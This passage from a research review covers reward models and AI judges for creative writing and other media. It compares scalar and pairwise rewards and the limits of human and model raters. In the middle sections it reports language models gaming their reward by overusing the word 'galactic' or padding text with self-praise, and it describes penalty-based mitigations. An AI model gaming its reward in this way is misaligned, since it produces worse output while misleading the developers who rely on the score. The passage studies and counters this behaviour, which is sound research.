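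They also replaced scores with comparisons. A frozen copy of the starting model compared every pair of stories in a group on each criterion, and a story's reward was the share of the other stories it beat. With eight stories and 13 criteria, each prompt requires up to 364 comparisons. The table shows how often each version beat the starting model on two writing tests, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Rubric | Reward | FictionBench (%) | Creative Writing v3 (%) |
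|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | Scores | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| All criteria from the start | Comparisons | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| Criteria added gradually | Scores | 55.7 | 61.4 |
| Criteria added gradually | Comparisons | 73.9 | 69.3 |

Most of the gain came from the comparisons. Adding criteria gradually gave a further 4.3 points on one test and 1.1 on the other, but the results depended on the order in which the criteria were added. Three other orders gave win rates of 73.9 to 81.0 per cent on FictionBench but 51.4 to 72.1 per cent on Creative Writing v3, so the benefit of adding criteria gradually is uncertain.

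The pattern reversed on HealthBench. Adding criteria gradually, with ordinary scores, raised the gain from 8.3 to 13.4 per cent, and comparisons raised it only to 14.6 per cent. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easy to score one answer at a time, while it is easier to judge whether a story has a clear plot by comparing it with another story.

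Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time. The judge was no stronger than the model it trained, so a developer doesn't always need a stronger model as the judge.

### Longer stories, self-praise and "galactic"

A preference judge can respond to qualities that nobody wrote down, but a generator can also exploit it in unexpected ways. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 12,414 story prompts with a Bradley–Terry judge of human preferences. The judge's score rose throughout training, but the model's score on Creative Writing v3 peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

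The habit also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the judge never scored. The prompts came from a Reddit forum for writers, and the share of this reasoning that named the forum grew from 1 to 59 per cent.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found other habits in models' Chinese writing. They trained the same base model twice, once using GRPO with a scalar judge and once using a generative judge that compared each text with another picked at random from the same group. The text received a reward of +1 if it won and −1 if it didn't. The table also includes a separate model that learned by imitation. "Explanation" is text in which the model explains or praises its own work. Another judge, trained on human preferences, scored the quality.

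| Training | Average length | Explanation | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar judge | 1,872 | 417 | 2.83 |
| Generative judge | 1,292 | 58 | 3.84 |
| Imitation | 1,251 | 125 | 3.31 |

The model trained with the scalar judge devoted more than a fifth of its average text to explanation or self-praise, and some of its outputs became unreadable. It still had the highest score on WritingBench, a public test.

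The scalar judge had looked better beforehand, picking the preferred text in 64.7 per cent of creative-writing pairs, compared with 57.5 per cent for the generative judge. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is evidently a poor guide to how reliable a judge remains once a generator is optimised against it. But the two runs also used different training algorithms, so the type of judge may not fully explain the difference in results.

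The difference was much smaller when both methods started from a model that had already learned to write by imitation. People preferred text from the model trained with the generative judge in 28 cases and text from the one trained with the scalar judge in 18, with 120 ties, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Baldo and colleagues' remedy is to look for new habits while training runs. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, marked to show which ones the judge scored above average. It looks for habits that the judge seems to reward and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every output, and the reward becomes

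reward = judge's score − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

With this method, the model's score on Creative Writing v3 peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Another language model assigned the scores and no people compared the stories, so the gain could partly reflect that model's preferences.

They also tried to fix the judge in a separate experiment on counselling conversations. They added 15,000 pairs showing the known habits to the judge's original 30,000 and restarted training. The generator found mostly new habits, and quality fell as before. One round of retraining was not enough, which fits the earlier finding that several rounds work better.

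### Loss of variety

"Galactic" is an extreme case of a common problem. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that GRPO and DPO both reduce variety, in different ways, because they optimise a single score.

Motwani and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. With a fixed rubric and ordinary scores, entropy fell to 73 per cent of its starting value. The stories repeated more phrases, and a few contained stray words from other languages. With comparisons and a gradual rubric, entropy stayed at 93 per cent. However, entropy measures the choice of words, so a model could keep it high while telling the same story in different words.

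*RISE-RL* compared six whole stories for each prompt. Its method guides the model towards selected criteria during training. This raised variety by 5.8 per cent over the starting model and improved quality.

### How the media differ

A judge can check the most in images, because a detailed request contains many facts about what should be visible. In speech, it can check the words and, in part, the voice. In sound effects, it can check whether the right events occur, but this is a poor guide to how good the clip sounds. In Lin and colleagues' data, neither the match with the request nor any of four existing automatic ratings correlated above 0.34 with perceived quality. A judge can check the least in fiction, where even the rubrics consist mostly of smaller matters of taste.

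Agreement between raters seems to depend more on what they are asked than on the medium. For sound effects, the reliability of one person's rating was about 0.44 for how well the sound matched the request but only 0.32 for quality, close to the 0.31 that Broukhim and colleagues found for spoken replies.

Agreement also depends on how much the two outputs differ in quality. All three of Motwani and colleagues' annotators agreed on 70.8 per cent of story pairs. If they had to pick a winner each time, two of them would agree about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent in *SpeechJudge*. But one story in each pair came from a trained model and the other from an untrained one, so the higher figure doesn't show that stories are easier to judge than speech. Similarly, in the video study, Gemini agreed with people 80 per cent of the time when one generator was clearly better and 60 per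 cent when both clips came from the same generator.

The media differ most in how quickly a person can notice that a generator is exploiting its judge's errors. A developer can see 16 images in a grid at a glance, and a fault as bad as the one ImageReward caused would be hard to miss. Sixteen ten-second clips take almost three minutes, because people have to hear them one at a time. Sixteen stories of 1,000 words take more than an hour to read, and a reader notices a repeated theme only after several of them.

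Text has the advantage that a program can search it. Once somebody suspects that "galactic" is overused, counting it takes seconds. Baldo and colleagues also automated the step of noticing such patterns, by having a model read many outputs side by side. An audio model could compare dozens of spoken readings and report what they share, but only if it can detect the fault. A model that describes the Cantonese voice as "calm and clear" would not have caught the extra six seconds of silence.
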